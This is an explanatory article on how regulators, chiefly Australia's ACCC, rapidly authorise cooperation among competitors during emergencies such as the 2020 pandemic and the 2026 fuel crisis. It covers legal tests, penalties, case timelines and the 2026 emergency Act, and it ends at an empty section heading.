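# Expedited and interim approval of competitor agreements during emergencies

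## Why competitors need permission to cooperate in an emergency

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rival companies to agree on things they are supposed to compete over, such as prices, output and customers. In wars, disasters and pandemics, governments have sometimes wanted rivals to agree on some of these things within days. In such emergencies, expedited and interim approval procedures let a public authority review a proposed agreement much faster than usual and give the companies some legal protection, usually temporary and subject to conditions. The strength of that protection varies greatly between countries.

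Suppose four companies supply a country with fuel, and tankers stop arriving. Each company knows only how much fuel it has in storage. The companies want to share their stock figures and divide up deliveries so that no town runs out while the next has plenty, but their lawyers tell them not to hold a call to arrange this because it could break competition law.

In March 2026, after war in the Middle East had restricted the supply of oil, Australia's four largest oil companies (Ampol, BP, Mobil and Viva) applied through their trade body to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for permission to cooperate. By the end of the week, the ACCC had granted them interim authorisation, which is temporary legal protection while the regulator considers the full application. This allowed them to exchange information and coordinate supply to relieve shortages, but not to discuss prices,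 which they had not asked to do. Mining companies, which use a lot of diesel, wanted to cooperate less closely but still thought they needed permission. "We want to be able to talk among companies about what is going on," the head of their lobby group said in ACAPMAG's *Big miners push ACCC for permission to collaborate on fuel* (2026), a trade magazine's reprint of a newspaper story.

The oil companies had good reason to seek permission before cooperating. On 19 March, the same week they applied, the regulator announced an investigation into alleged anti-competitive conduct by each of them, according to the ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026).

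### What the law forbids

The oldest of the three relevant prohibitions is Section 1 of the US *Sherman Act*, which Congress enacted in 1890. It makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would prohibit a large share of ordinary business contracts, so the courts have limited it to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the two methods courts use to decide what is unreasonable in its analysis of pacing agreements, which are proposed agreements among AI developers to slow their work. Price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation and output restrictions are illegal "per se", meaning that a court does not ask whether the particular agreement did any harm. Courts judge a restraint that accompanies a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harm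 to competition.

Good motives help less than one might expect under either method. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because the rule of reason is a test of how an agreement affects competition, not of whether competition itself is dangerous.

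Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limiting production and sharing markets or sources of supply. Unlike the Sherman Act, it has a written exception for agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving it, and not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

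Australia's rules are in Part IV of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. The ACCC lists cartel conduct as competitors agreeing to fix prices, share markets, control output or rig bids. Making such an agreement and giving effect to it are separate breaches, and each can be a civil or criminal matter. Other forms of cooperation, including exchanging information, are unlawful only if they have the purpose or likely effect of substantially lessening competition.

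The law therefore treats the two parts of the fuel companies' plan differently. Pooling stock figures is risky because rivals who know each other's shortages can guess each other's prices, but a court in any of these systems would ordinarily consider the circumstances. Deciding which company serves which town is market sharing on its face, but it is also the part of the plan that gets the diesel delivered.

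### Penalties and private suits

A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to US$100 million, and an individual up to US$1 million and ten years in prison. During the fuel crisis, Australia doubled the fixed amount in its maximum corporate penalty from A$50 million to A$100 million for conduct from 28 March 2026, according to White & Case's *Australia increases penalties for competition and consumer law breaches* (2026). The maximum is the highest applicable of that amount, three times the benefit from the breach or, where a court cannot determine the benefit, 30 per cent of the company's turnover over the relevant period. The Australian Treasury's *New legislation passes parliament to double penalties for petrol price misconduct* (2026) presented the higher penalties and the clearance for fuel suppliers to coordinate as parts of one policy. An executive reading it could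 fairly conclude that the government welcomed cooperation it had permitted, but that cooperating without permission now risked a much larger penalty.

Individuals in Australia risk up to ten years in jail or a criminal fine of A$660,000 per offence for cartel conduct, or a civil penalty of up to A$2.5 million. The ACCC warns that a company is not allowed to indemnify its officers against the civil liability. Attempts can be penalised even if they fail. White & Case report that the largest competition penalties yet imposed in Australia on a company (A$57.5 million, against BlueScope Steel in 2023) and on an individual (A$1 million, in March 2026) were both for attempted cartel conduct.

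The European Commission fines companies, not individuals, up to 10 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It imposed more than €42 billion in fines between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

Private parties, as well as regulators, can sue competitors that cooperate in an emergency. In the United States, section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone whose business or property an antitrust violation has injured sue for three times the loss, plus legal costs. Each participant is liable for the full damages and cannot make the others contribute. State attorneys general can also sue for treble damages on behalf of their residents. Claimants in Europe and Australia can sue too, but only for their actual loss. A regulator's support therefore doesn't remove the legal risk of joining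 an emergency agreement. An independent distributor that got no diesel during a shortage can still sue, and in the US a jury may hear the case years later, when few people remember how bad the shortage looked.

### Self-assessment and its limits

Companies usually don't ask permission to cooperate. They decide with their lawyers whether an agreement is lawful, a practice known as self-assessment. The EU system has relied on it since May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 ended the practice of notifying agreements to the Commission for exemption. In its *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation* on revising that regulation, the International Chamber of Commerce asked the Commission to keep this approach. US companies have always assessed their own agreements, but they now have less official guidance. When the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaborations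 in December 2024, they told companies to review "the relevant statutes and caselaw" instead, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* (2026). The agencies opened a public inquiry on possible replacement guidance in February 2026.

Self-assessment is workable when the parties have a few months and a settled plan. Economists define the market, lawyers compare the deal with decided cases, and the parties drop whatever they cannot justify. This is much harder in an emergency, when time is short and plans are unsettled. According to the ACCC's *COVID-19-related authorisations* (2021), businesses could not predict in 2020 which kinds of collaboration they would need, so they had no fixed agreement to assess. A test such as "indispensable" is also hard to apply when nobody yet knows the size of the shortage.

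Companies also have little financial incentive to take even a small legal risk. If a lawyer is 95 per cent confident that dividing the deliveries is lawful, the remaining 5 per cent chance of a A$100 million penalty has an expected cost of A$5 million, before any private claims. Most of the benefit of getting diesel to a rival's customers goes to those customers. Every participant also has to agree. If four legal departments each have an 80 per cent chance of approving the plan, and decide independently, all four will approve it only about 41 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a plan can fail in this way even when each company's lawyers think it is probably lawful.

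General statements from regulators are of limited help. In 2020 many authorities announced that they would not take action against reasonable crisis cooperation. The ACCC pointed out that such statements are difficult to draft because they have to be general enough to be safe as principles and specific enough for a company to tell whether it qualifies. Some authorities eventually opened informal channels so that companies could ask.

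A respectable contrary view is that most useful crisis cooperation is already lawful and that the demand for permission mainly reflects nervous lawyers. When the Justice Department announced the February 2026 inquiry, it described many collaborations among competitors as good for competition. Some emergency coordination hardly involves agreements between competitors. In one early success in the Australian fuel crisis, Santos, a producer, brought forward a delivery of crude oil to Viva's refinery, which looks like an ordinary dealing between a supplier and its customer. New Zealand changed its law during the pandemic so that its regulator could grant interim authorisations, and the ACCC understands that nobody ever sought one. Australia received 33 pandemic-related applications, but it has no general exception for beneficial agreements like Europe's, so its companies had to ask about things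 that a German or French company might simply have done. The ACCC also thought some of the enquiries it received were opportunistic, or sought protection that would be merely "nice to have".

This view seems right about much information sharing, joint logistics and bilateral supply. It is much weaker when the useful act is itself forbidden, such as allocating towns among suppliers, agreeing who will make which medicine, or agreeing that everyone will hold back a product. Fast approval matters most for these acts, and a company with only a few days may not be able to tell whether its plan involves one of them.

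### Immunity, defence and forbearance

What an applicant gets at the end of a fast procedure takes one of three legal forms.

Immunity is the strongest form of permission. In Australia, the regulator can grant an authorisation, a formal decision that allows specified conduct that competition law might otherwise forbid. While the authorisation lasts, neither the regulator nor a private claimant can bring a competition case over that conduct. A class exemption gives the same protection to anyone who meets its conditions, without an individual decision. In the United Kingdom, a minister can make an exclusion order, which removes named agreements from the competition prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy.

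A statutory defence is weaker because it does not prevent a lawsuit. Under US emergency law, companies that join a voluntary agreement sponsored and supervised by the government can raise this as a defence if they are sued. They must prove that their conduct fell within the agreement and followed its rules. If they do, they win, but by then they may have spent years and a good deal of money on the case.

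Under forbearance, an authority states that it does not intend to act. The European Commission does this by comfort letter, as it did for makers of generic medicines in 2020. The US Department of Justice uses a business review letter, which states its present enforcement intention towards proposed conduct. Neither letter changes the law or binds private claimants. In arguing for its own system, the ACCC correctly noted that forbearance would not have prevented third-party actions, which it considered a real possibility given how much disruption the pandemic had caused.

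The procedures also differ in when they can be used. Some are available at any time, while others require a government to declare an emergency or make an order first. Australia now has both kinds. Under a 2026 amendment, the ACCC can use streamlined powers only once the Treasurer has declared exceptional circumstances or a national emergency declaration is in force, while its older powers remain available (ACCC, 2026).

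| Procedure | Legal effect | Trigger | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim authorisation (Australia) | Immunity | None; apply at any time | Barred under Australian competition law |
| Emergency authorisation or class exemption (Australia, 2026 Act) | Immunity | Government declaration | Barred under Australian competition law |
| Exclusion order (UK) | Immunity | Ministerial order | No claim under the excluded UK prohibition |
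| Voluntary agreement (US) | Statutory defence | Government sponsorship | Possible; defendant must prove the defence |
| Comfort letter (EU) | Forbearance | None, but the Commission may decline to write | Possible |
| Business review letter (US) | Forbearance | None; apply at any time | Possible, with treble damages |

Requiring a minister's declaration can add a delay beyond the time needed for the approval itself. The oil companies had their interim authorisation in March 2026 because that route needed no declaration. The first class exemption under the new Australian powers covers conduct from 23 June, the day the Treasurer's declaration came into force, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues first 'exceptional circumstances' class exemption* (2026). Part of the gap since the conflict began in February is the time Parliament took to pass the Act, but even with the Act in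 place, companies must wait for a minister to declare publicly that the circumstances are exceptional.

### Five questions to ask of each procedure

Anyone comparing these routes needs to know who decides, what test they apply, how much evidence they require, how quickly they decide, and what protection the parties get and against whom.

Whether a competition regulator or a minister approves an agreement affects more than the speed of the decision. A regulator knows the industry and tends to worry about what the companies will do with each other's information. A minister can consider matters outside the regulator's remit, such as national security, but is more exposed to lobbying.

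The test can vary within a single country. The ACCC must normally find that the public benefit outweighs the detriment before it grants a final authorisation. It can grant an interim one if it thinks the step "appropriate", considering urgency, harm to the applicant and others, and whether the market could return to its earlier state afterwards. Under the 2026 powers, it asks whether the coordination is likely to assist the response to, or recovery from, the declared circumstances. An applicant would waste days by preparing a full cost-benefit case for either of the last two tests.

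A regulator acting quickly decides on less evidence and adds safeguards to compensate. In 2020 the ACCC consulted less widely and cleared broader conduct than usual, but it imposed reporting duties and kept the power to revoke its approvals at any time. Most of its decisions took between a few hours and a few days, compared with a standard target of 28 days for urgent requests.

Immunity under Australian law does not protect a company from an American plaintiff. The Sherman Act can apply to conduct abroad that has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on US domestic or import trade, and Article 101 likewise covers agreements made outside Europe that take effect there. Companies that sell worldwide may therefore need several approvals for one agreement, and their legal risk depends on the weakest approval.

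### Choosing a route

A company with a crisis plan and little time can work through the choice in this order.

1. Ask whether one company can do the job alone, or with its own suppliers and customers. If so, it probably needs no clearance for an agreement with rivals.
2. Cut the plan down to what the emergency requires, and take out price.
3. If what remains does not share markets, limit output or rig bids, and the lawyers can write down why it is lawful in the time available, rely on self-assessment and keep the record.
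4. If it does any of those things, or the lawyers cannot agree, list every country whose law applies and everyone who might sue there.
5. Where immunity is on offer, apply for it first. In Australia, check whether a declaration is in force; if not, ask for interim authorisation in the ordinary way.
6. In the United States, if private suits are the main worry, ask the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement. If the main worry is prosecution, a business review letter may be enough. In the EU, ask the Commission for a comfort letter.
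7. Until the protection arrives, do only the parts that are lawful without it.

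## Applying for interim authorisation in Australia

Companies can request interim authorisation only as part of an application for full authorisation, which the ACCC has six months to decide. Interim authorisation protects them in the meantime. In an emergency, this request usually matters more than the rest of the application. All 33 pandemic-related applications included one, and in its April 2021 review of them, the ACCC regarded the interim grant as in many ways its critical decision.

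### From first call to final determination

The process starts with an informal conversation with ACCC staff. During the pandemic, staff talked to companies before they applied and warned them about parts of a plan likely to raise concerns. Some companies changed their plans as a result, and others dropped them. The conversation is worthwhile even for an applicant in a hurry, because the ACCC can decide within a day or two only if it has no serious objection to the plan.

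Applicants have to explain who wants to cooperate, on what and for how long, but they do not have to predict every step. In April 2020 the Australian Institute of Petroleum (AIP), the trade body of the big oil companies, applied on behalf of its refiner members and any companies that might join them later. It sought permission for them to make any arrangement with the broad purpose of keeping Australia supplied with fuel and using its refineries and storage efficiently. The request also covered their dealings with wholesale customers, crude oil suppliers and trucking firms.

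AIP applied on 2 April and received interim authorisation on 3 April, which let the companies start cooperating at once, subject to conditions. Under the conditions in the ACCC's *Description of Conduct* (2020), an entry in its public register, AIP had to notify the regulator of any material arrangements, the regulator could demand information, and no other company could join without the regulator's approval.

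The ACCC opened a public consultation on 14 April, 11 days after it had granted interim authorisation, and took submissions until 1 May. On 20 May it revoked the first interim authorisation and replaced it with one that more closely matched how the companies now proposed to cooperate. AIP had to report on every meeting held under the new authorisation and on any action the companies took as a result. An applicant can therefore start with a broad request and refine it once the emergency is better understood, but should expect closer supervision in return.

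On 23 July the ACCC published a draft determination, which is a proposed decision with reasons. AIP had asked for protection for 12 months after the final decision, and the ACCC proposed six. The ACCC's *Proposal to allow continued cooperation on fuel supply security measures* (2020) invited comments until 14 August. The final determination came on 10 September and allowed the cooperation until 31 March 2021. It was due to take effect on 2 October, which left time for anyone to challenge it in the Australian Competition Tribunal. Interim protection normally continues until the final determination takes effect, so the companies did not face a gap in protection.

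Other applicants in 2020 went through the same stages.

| Applicant | Applied | Interim grant | Draft | Final | Protected until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | 20 March | 23 March | 15 July | 3 September | 31 March 2021 |
| Fuel companies | 2 April | 3 April | 23 July | 10 September | 31 March 2021 |
| Victorian hospitals | 3 April | 7 April | 9 July | 13 August | 30 September 2021 |
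| Retail tenants | 17 April | 22 April | 2 July | 6 August | 1 September 2021 |

The fuel companies had about 182 days of protection under interim authorisation and about 180 days under final authorisation. About half of their protection, including when the emergency was at its worst, therefore came from decisions the ACCC made before completing its full assessment.

### What the interim test requires

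Under section 91 of the Competition and Consumer Act, the ACCC can grant interim authorisation where "appropriate", without the full weighing of benefit against detriment required for a final decision. Because that word gives applicants very little guidance, the ACCC's reasons in earlier cases are the best guide to what it wants to see.

The ACCC's decision on the banks is a good example because it was one of the first and the ACCC published its reasoning. On 19 March 2020 the Australian Banking Association applied for permission for its retail members to agree on a relief package for small businesses. Eleven banks had already committed to it, subject to approval. A business could defer all repayments for six months if it had less than A$3 million of total debt and was up to date with its repayments at the start of the year. The bank would add the unpaid interest to the loan and recover it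 through a longer term or higher repayments, but could not demand it as a lump sum. Customers had to ask for the relief, and the banks would take their word that the pandemic had affected them.

The ACCC granted interim authorisation the next day. According to the ACCC's *Australian Banking Association* (2020), the agreement was unlikely to change competition between banks materially, and the market could largely return to its earlier state after the emergency. The package was temporary and applied only to existing loans. Any member bank could offer it, and each could still compete by giving its customers better terms, as several had said they would.

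The ACCC expected significant benefits. Small businesses would get quick relief through a simple process, and the banks could run one publicity campaign instead of explaining eleven different schemes. Much of the supporting evidence came from the association that applied, including the claim that the package would cover 98 per cent of Australian small businesses. The ACCC had not consulted the public, because it thought the need too urgent and the benefits compelling. It warned that the grant did not indicate what its final decision would be.

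Public benefit therefore matters at the interim stage too, although the ACCC does not have to finish weighing it. The main difference between the stages is how much harm a mistake would do. If the banks' package had turned out to be harmful, the ACCC could have stopped it, and most customers would have been roughly where they were before. This reasoning is weaker when an agreement involves exchanging information, because fuel companies that have told each other how much diesel they hold and who is buying it still have that information after the authorisation is revoked.

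*ACCC to the Rescue*, written by the law firm Bird & Bird after the first 17 grants, lists the ACCC's usual questions. The regulator asked whether the need was urgent, whether a government body was involved, and whether the conduct was temporary. It also asked whether participants could opt in or out, whether the conduct concerned prices, and whether the ACCC could review the authorisation at any time. None of these is a legal requirement, but an applicant with good answers to most of them has a much easier case.

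Applicants in 2020 generally also had to show why they needed to act together. The ACCC looked for conduct that would meet a need faster or more efficiently than the government or companies acting alone could. Companies tend to neglect this point, but an application that describes the emergency at length without explaining why one supplier cannot deal with it alone omits much of what the regulator wants to know.

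### How quickly the ACCC decided

The following distribution is based on a chart in the ACCC's review, which shows the time between application and interim grant for the first 29 grants of the pandemic.

| Business days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ACCC took a median of two business days and a mean of just under three to grant interim authorisation, against a standard target of 20 business days for urgent requests. It made 27 of the 29 grants within a week. The slowest, at 11 days, appears to be for 7-Eleven's request to coordinate closing some of its stores or shortening their hours while demand was low, which was less pressing than a shortage of hospital beds.

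These figures slightly understate how long the process took for the companies. The count begins when the application arrives, so it excludes the informal discussions beforehand and the time rivals and their lawyers needed to agree on a plan. It also excludes weekends, so the supermarkets' grant counts as one business day, although they applied on a Friday and waited until Monday afternoon.

Most of the 33 applications arrived within six weeks of mid-March 2020, and the ACCC normally receives about that many in a year. It put non-urgent work aside and moved staff to handle them. Project teams worked weekends and late nights, and specialists in telecommunications, energy, small business and fuel helped them assess applications from those industries. The commissioners met several times a week instead of once. That alone made a large difference, because an application that arrived just after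 a weekly meeting would have waited nearly a week for the next one.

The ACCC also saved time by consulting less and approving broader conduct. It relied instead on reporting duties and its power to revoke interim authorisation, so much of the scrutiny happened after the grant. How well that scrutiny works depends on the quality of the reports the ACCC receives and the time its staff have to read them.

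How closely another regulator could match these times depends on whether it has staff to reassign and the legal power to decide before finishing its investigation. The ACCC had both, but the Australian government has still called the ordinary authorisation framework "burdensome and slow", according to *Coordination in a crisis*, a note by the law firm Gadens on the 2026 emergency Act. That criticism is more plausible for the months of submissions and draft decisions than for the interim stage, which took a median of two days.

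### Supermarkets, hospitals and landlords

On Friday 20 March 2020, as shoppers were emptying the shelves, the supermarket chain Coles applied to the ACCC on behalf of itself, Woolworths, Aldi and the wholesaler Metcash for authorisation to coordinate the supply and fair distribution of groceries. Unlike the banks, the supermarkets had no finished agreement to show the ACCC, and they could not list in advance everything they might need to agree on.

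The Department of Home Affairs had set up a Supermarket Taskforce with members from government, including the ACCC, and from the supermarkets and their supply chain. On Monday 23 March, the ACCC granted interim authorisation for agreements that resulted from the Taskforce's recommendations. Other grocery retailers could join, and any retailer, supplier or transport company could opt out of an arrangement. The authorisation did not allow the supermarkets to agree on retail prices.

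The ACCC approves a way of making decisions, rather than each decision, and is present when the companies make them. This is useful for applicants who have to apply before they know what the plan will be. The ACCC later said it was satisfied that the collaborations had served consumers and the economy. However, it had taken part in the process it was judging, and it did not publish a measurement of how much the coordination had improved supply.

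The supermarkets' protection also lasted much longer than the panic buying that prompted it. Their final authorisation was due to expire on 31 March 2021, and shortly before then Coles asked for another year. The ACCC granted a new interim authorisation while it considered the request, because restrictions could still return at short notice. The ACCC limited most of its final pandemic authorisations to a year or less, but companies that can show continuing uncertainty may get more than one authorisation.

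Each Australian state and territory wanted to use its public and private hospitals as a single system, so that one hospital might take only COVID-19 patients while others treated everyone else. Dividing up patients in this way could amount to market sharing between competing private hospitals. Victoria's health department applied on Friday 3 April 2020 for itself, public hospitals and named owners of private ones. The ACCC granted interim authorisation the following Tuesday, on condition that the department sent it regular updates and told it which other private providers were joining.

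By June the department had a more detailed plan. It wanted to put hospitals into "cluster groups" that would prepare for outbreaks in particular regions and coordinate the response to them. On 17 June the ACCC revoked the April authorisation and granted a replacement that included the groups. The other states and territories received equivalent authorisations. These applications were probably the easiest of the pandemic to justify, because a public body ran each arrangement, reported on it and made no profit from it.

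The shopping centre landlords raised a more awkward problem because they wanted to coordinate how they treated their own customers. On 2 April 2020 the shopping centre owner Scentre Group and the Shopping Centre Council of Australia applied to agree on rent relief for small and medium-sized tenants. The ACCC granted interim authorisation the next day and required them to give it at least 24 hours' notice of any relief measure. This gave the ACCC time to object, and it could back an objection by revoking the authorisation.

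On 17 April the Australian Retailers Association applied for similar protection so that its members could negotiate collectively with landlords, and the ACCC agreed on 22 April. Landlords acting together have more bargaining power than a single shopkeeper, so authorising one side of a negotiation may be a good reason to authorise the other.

The landlords' protection lasted 46 days. The federal government introduced a mandatory code for small business leases, and on 15 May the Shopping Centre Council withdrew its application because its members no longer needed to coordinate their own relief. The ACCC revoked the interim authorisation on 19 May because interim protection depends on a live application. It had not accused the landlords of misusing the authorisation. On the same day, the ACCC authorised the National Retail Association and five other trade bodies to negotiate for their tenant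 members and to let their landlord members discuss relief.

### What the ACCC would not allow

When it released its review, the ACCC said it had not authorised businesses to discuss, negotiate or agree on the prices of goods and services. That was true of groceries and petrol, but it is too simple a description of all the cases. Landlords could agree on reducing or deferring rent, which is a price, and the banks agreed on when borrowers would pay their interest. Bird & Bird also report that Regional Express, an airline that serves country towns, could coordinate flight schedules and share revenue with its rivals, on condition that fares did not rise.

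The ACCC let competitors agree on concessions to customers but not on price increases. A plan that involves prices may still be authorised if it can only help customers and each company remains free to offer better terms.

The ACCC did not reject any of the 33 applications in a final determination. It authorised 28, and the applicants withdrew the other five. Its staff discouraged weak or opportunistic proposals before anyone filed them, so the success rate among formal applications gives little idea of how strict the ACCC was.

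The ACCC has refused interim authorisation in one recorded case. Private Healthcare Australia, which represents health insurers, had authorisation for relief measures during the pandemic, and in early 2021 it asked the ACCC to extend and widen that protection. Among other things, the insurers wanted to coordinate how they released their "deferred claims liability", the money they had set aside for treatment that patients had postponed. The ACCC extended the existing protection but declined to grant interim authorisation for the new conduct because the applicants had not shown that coordinating was better than each insurer deciding for itself in competition with the others. Private Healthcare Australia withdrew its application on 8 April 2021.

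By then the insurers were a year into the pandemic, and the case for urgency was weaker. The decision suggests that the ACCC examines a request to expand an emergency agreement more closely than the original request. It also shows that the ACCC can apply the interim test to exclude part of a plan and let the rest proceed.

### Fuel in 2020 and in 2026

The ACCC granted interim authorisation quickly in 2020, but companies may not always have needed it. In August of that year, with the final determination on the fuel companies' application due within weeks, the ACCC wrote to the chief executive of their trade body, the Australian Institute of Petroleum (AIP). The letter, *Australian Institute of Petroleum application for authorisation AA1000488* (2020), noted that interim authorisation had been in place for about four and a half months and that the ACCC knew of no instance in which AIP or its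 members had relied on it. Demand for petrol was recovering, with national sales in July only 11 per cent below those of a year earlier, and Ampol planned to restart its Brisbane refinery. The ACCC asked AIP what it had done under the authorisation and why it still needed it, and suggested that AIP might withdraw its application.

AIP did not withdraw, and in September it received the six-month authorisation. The ACCC explained in *Oil companies authorised to cooperate to secure fuel supplies during COVID-19* that the pandemic's effects on the industry might fade enough in that time, and that a shorter period would reduce the risk of lasting effects on fuel markets.

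An authorisation that nobody uses can be defensible, because companies may want to know that they can act within hours if supply fails, even if the failure never comes. But it still takes up the regulator's time, even if the companies behave perfectly. In this case, ACCC staff assessed an application, ran two consultations and supervised an agreement that may have had no practical effect, during the busiest period the authorisation team had known. The regulator could make it a standard condition that participants report after a few months whether they have used the protection, which would take little effort.

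In April 2020 Australia had more refining capacity than it could use, but in March 2026, during the fuel crisis, some towns were running short of diesel. The ACCC received AIP's application late on Wednesday 18 March and granted interim authorisation that Friday.

The new conditions reflected the shortage. In 2020 they had mostly required the companies to keep the regulator informed. This time the ACCC was worried about independent distributors and wholesalers, which supply many country areas and buy much of their fuel from the major companies they compete with. If four large suppliers decide together where scarce diesel should go, they can leave the independents short even without discussing price. The ACCC therefore required each company to follow any direction or advice from federal, state or territory governments about prioritising supply to independents, and added further conditions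 to keep independent distribution going.

This condition has unusual reach because it refers to advice. Companies can ordinarily ignore government advice, but under the authorisation, a company that did so would breach a condition of its legal protection.

The ACCC can still investigate companies it has authorised. It announced its investigation of the four companies the day before it granted the authorisation. The Australian Institute of Petroleum (2026) complained that the investigation was "an unwelcome distraction from the urgent tasks at hand", which is understandable given that the companies were trying to get diesel to farmers. But the two decisions were consistent. Interim authorisation takes effect when the ACCC grants it, so it could not excuse anything the companies had done earlier, and it never covered pricing.

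There is little evidence of how the companies used the protection. Retail diesel prices kept rising in the first days after the grant, and the ACCC recorded an average of 303.5 cents a litre in the five largest cities on 25 March, up 27.8 cents in a week. Wholesale prices rose by 31.3 cents over the same week, so retailers were not widening their margins over current wholesale prices. This is weak evidence against collusion on retail prices, but a week of city averages is not enough to tell whether the companies coordinated any deliveries or whether country towns got more diesel as a result.

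AIP had asked for 12 months of final authorisation. On 27 March the ACCC was still consulting, with submissions due by 14 April. Its ordinary six-month limit for deciding would have expired in mid-September, but it is unclear whether it made a final determination. The 12 August *Competition and Consumer Law Round-Up* (K&L Gates, 2026), a law firm's summary of recent ACCC decisions, lists an authorisation for an air cargo alliance and interim authorisation for a cash distribution venture, but nothing for the fuel companies. They may have had less need for authorisation by then, because since 23 June a class exemption under the 2026 emergency Act had covered coordination in response to the same supply disruption.

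## Exemptions that depend on a government declaration or order

The class exemption that has covered fuel companies in Australia since June 2026 required the Treasurer to declare that the circumstances were exceptional. Without that declaration, the regulator could not have used its new powers. In the United Kingdom, a minister can exempt an agreement without any decision by the regulator. Both countries make an elected politician responsible for relaxing competition law.

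Australia's law is the Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026 (Act No. 48). The government introduced it in the Senate on 13 May, and the Senate passed it the next day. The House of Representatives received and passed it on 25 May, and the Governor-General assented on 26 May. No parliamentary committee examined it during those 12 days, as the law firm Mallesons noted in *Cooperation in a Crisis* (2026).

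### What the Act added

From September 2020, Australia had a special ground for authorising cooperation in emergencies, but the ACCC could use it only while a national emergency declaration was in force. The Governor-General makes that declaration on the advice of the Prime Minister, who must be satisfied that the emergency has caused, or is likely to cause, nationally significant harm. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, lists the types of harm that count: harm to life or health, to animals or plants, to property or to the environment, and disruption to an essential service. The list does not include harm to the economy, so a fuel shortage that made freight very expensive but disrupted no essential service might not have qualified.

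Before the 2026 Act, the ACCC had to find that the public benefit of the conduct outweighed the detriment, even in a national emergency. The Act replaced this ground with streamlined powers that the ACCC can use under a national emergency declaration or the new exceptional circumstances declaration. The Act therefore created an easier trigger and lowered the test for national emergencies.

The ACCC's ordinary powers, including interim authorisation, did not change. A separate part of the Act allows much larger penalties under the Oil Code of Conduct, the mandatory code for petrol and diesel suppliers. The code contained no civil penalties at the time.

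### The Treasurer's declaration

Before making a declaration, the Treasurer must be satisfied that exceptional circumstances are causing significant harm to the Australian economy or to consumers, or are likely to arise and cause such harm. The Treasurer must also be satisfied that giving the ACCC its emergency powers is in the public interest. Parliament did not define "exceptional circumstances", so the words have their ordinary meaning.

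The government emphasised that the Treasurer can act when harm is likely. In the speech introducing the bill, it described the powers as "pre-emptive" and gave the example of businesses working together to use less fuel before a shortage.

A declaration can last only as long as the Treasurer considers necessary for managing the emergency, up to a maximum of six months. The Treasurer can then extend it any number of times, by up to three months each time. In the text of the Act, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026* (2026), the power to extend refers only to circumstances that are already causing harm. A precautionary declaration therefore seems to expire after six months if the harm has not occurred by then, although nothing in the wording prevents the Treasurer from making a new one.

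Either House of Parliament can vote to cancel, or "disallow", a declaration. When a declaration ends, so does every approval that depends on it. Companies that plan to rely on an approval for several months could therefore lose it through a change of mind by the Treasurer, the ACCC or either House.

### What the ACCC decides

Once a declaration is in force, the ACCC can authorise particular conduct on application or issue a class exemption for a kind of conduct. In either case, it must be satisfied that the conduct would, or probably would, help the country deal with the declared circumstances or recover from them.

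The ACCC must also consider the likely public benefit and detriment but, as Gadens point out, it does not have to find that the benefit is greater. Suppose four large suppliers have a plan that would get diesel to farms during harvest, but would probably also cause independent distributors to lose some customers permanently. For an ordinary final authorisation, the ACCC would have to decide which effect was larger. Under the emergency test, it could approve the plan if it was satisfied that the diesel would reach the farms and had considered the harm to the independents.

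The ACCC could also refuse, because the Act allows it to grant "such authorisation as it considers appropriate". An agreement must help with the emergency to be approved, but that does not guarantee approval. The ACCC (2026) has promised safeguards so that coordination "goes no further than necessary". This standard is stricter than the statutory test, which does not mention necessity, and different commissioners could take a looser view.

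The two kinds of approval differ in ways that matter to the companies relying on them.

| | Emergency authorisation | Emergency class exemption |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A company applies | The ACCC can act without an application |
| Who gets protection | The applicant, others named in the application, and any later participants the ACCC specifies | Anyone whose conduct meets the terms |
| Publication | Can wait until after the declaration ends | Public, as legislation |
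| Parliamentary veto | No | Yes, by either House |
| Withdrawal | Takes effect the next business day | Immediate for a company that receives a notice |

An applicant for an authorisation fills in the ACCC's form and pays no fee, whereas an ordinary application costs A$7,500. The ACCC does not have to consult anyone. It must give written reasons for its decision, but the Act sets no deadline for the decision. The procedure is faster because it has fewer compulsory steps, but its speed still depends on whether the ACCC has staff available to read the application.

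The ACCC can attach conditions, including a requirement to get its approval before doing certain things. The government's explanatory memorandum, the commentary that accompanies a bill, describes conditions as a way to address the worrying part of a plan without refusing the whole plan. The immunity does not apply "if any of the conditions are not complied with", and this wording does not limit the loss to the company at fault. Companies in a joint arrangement therefore have good reason to check that the others are filing their reports.

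Businesses do not have to apply for a class exemption, but each must judge whether its conduct falls within the terms. This brings back self-assessment, though the question is narrower and probably easier. A lawyer has to decide whether an agreement matches a published description, rather than whether it substantially lessens competition.

The ACCC can revoke an authorisation if the conduct no longer helps, if it considers the conduct "not appropriate", if the applicant gave it materially false information, or if someone has broken a condition. The second ground is so broad that the others hardly limit the ACCC's power to revoke. Companies also cannot appeal the merits of a class exemption to the Competition Tribunal because the exemption is a form of legislation, according to another law firm's guide, Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC gains fast track exemption and authorisation powers in exceptional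 circumstances* (2026).

### Backdating and delayed publication

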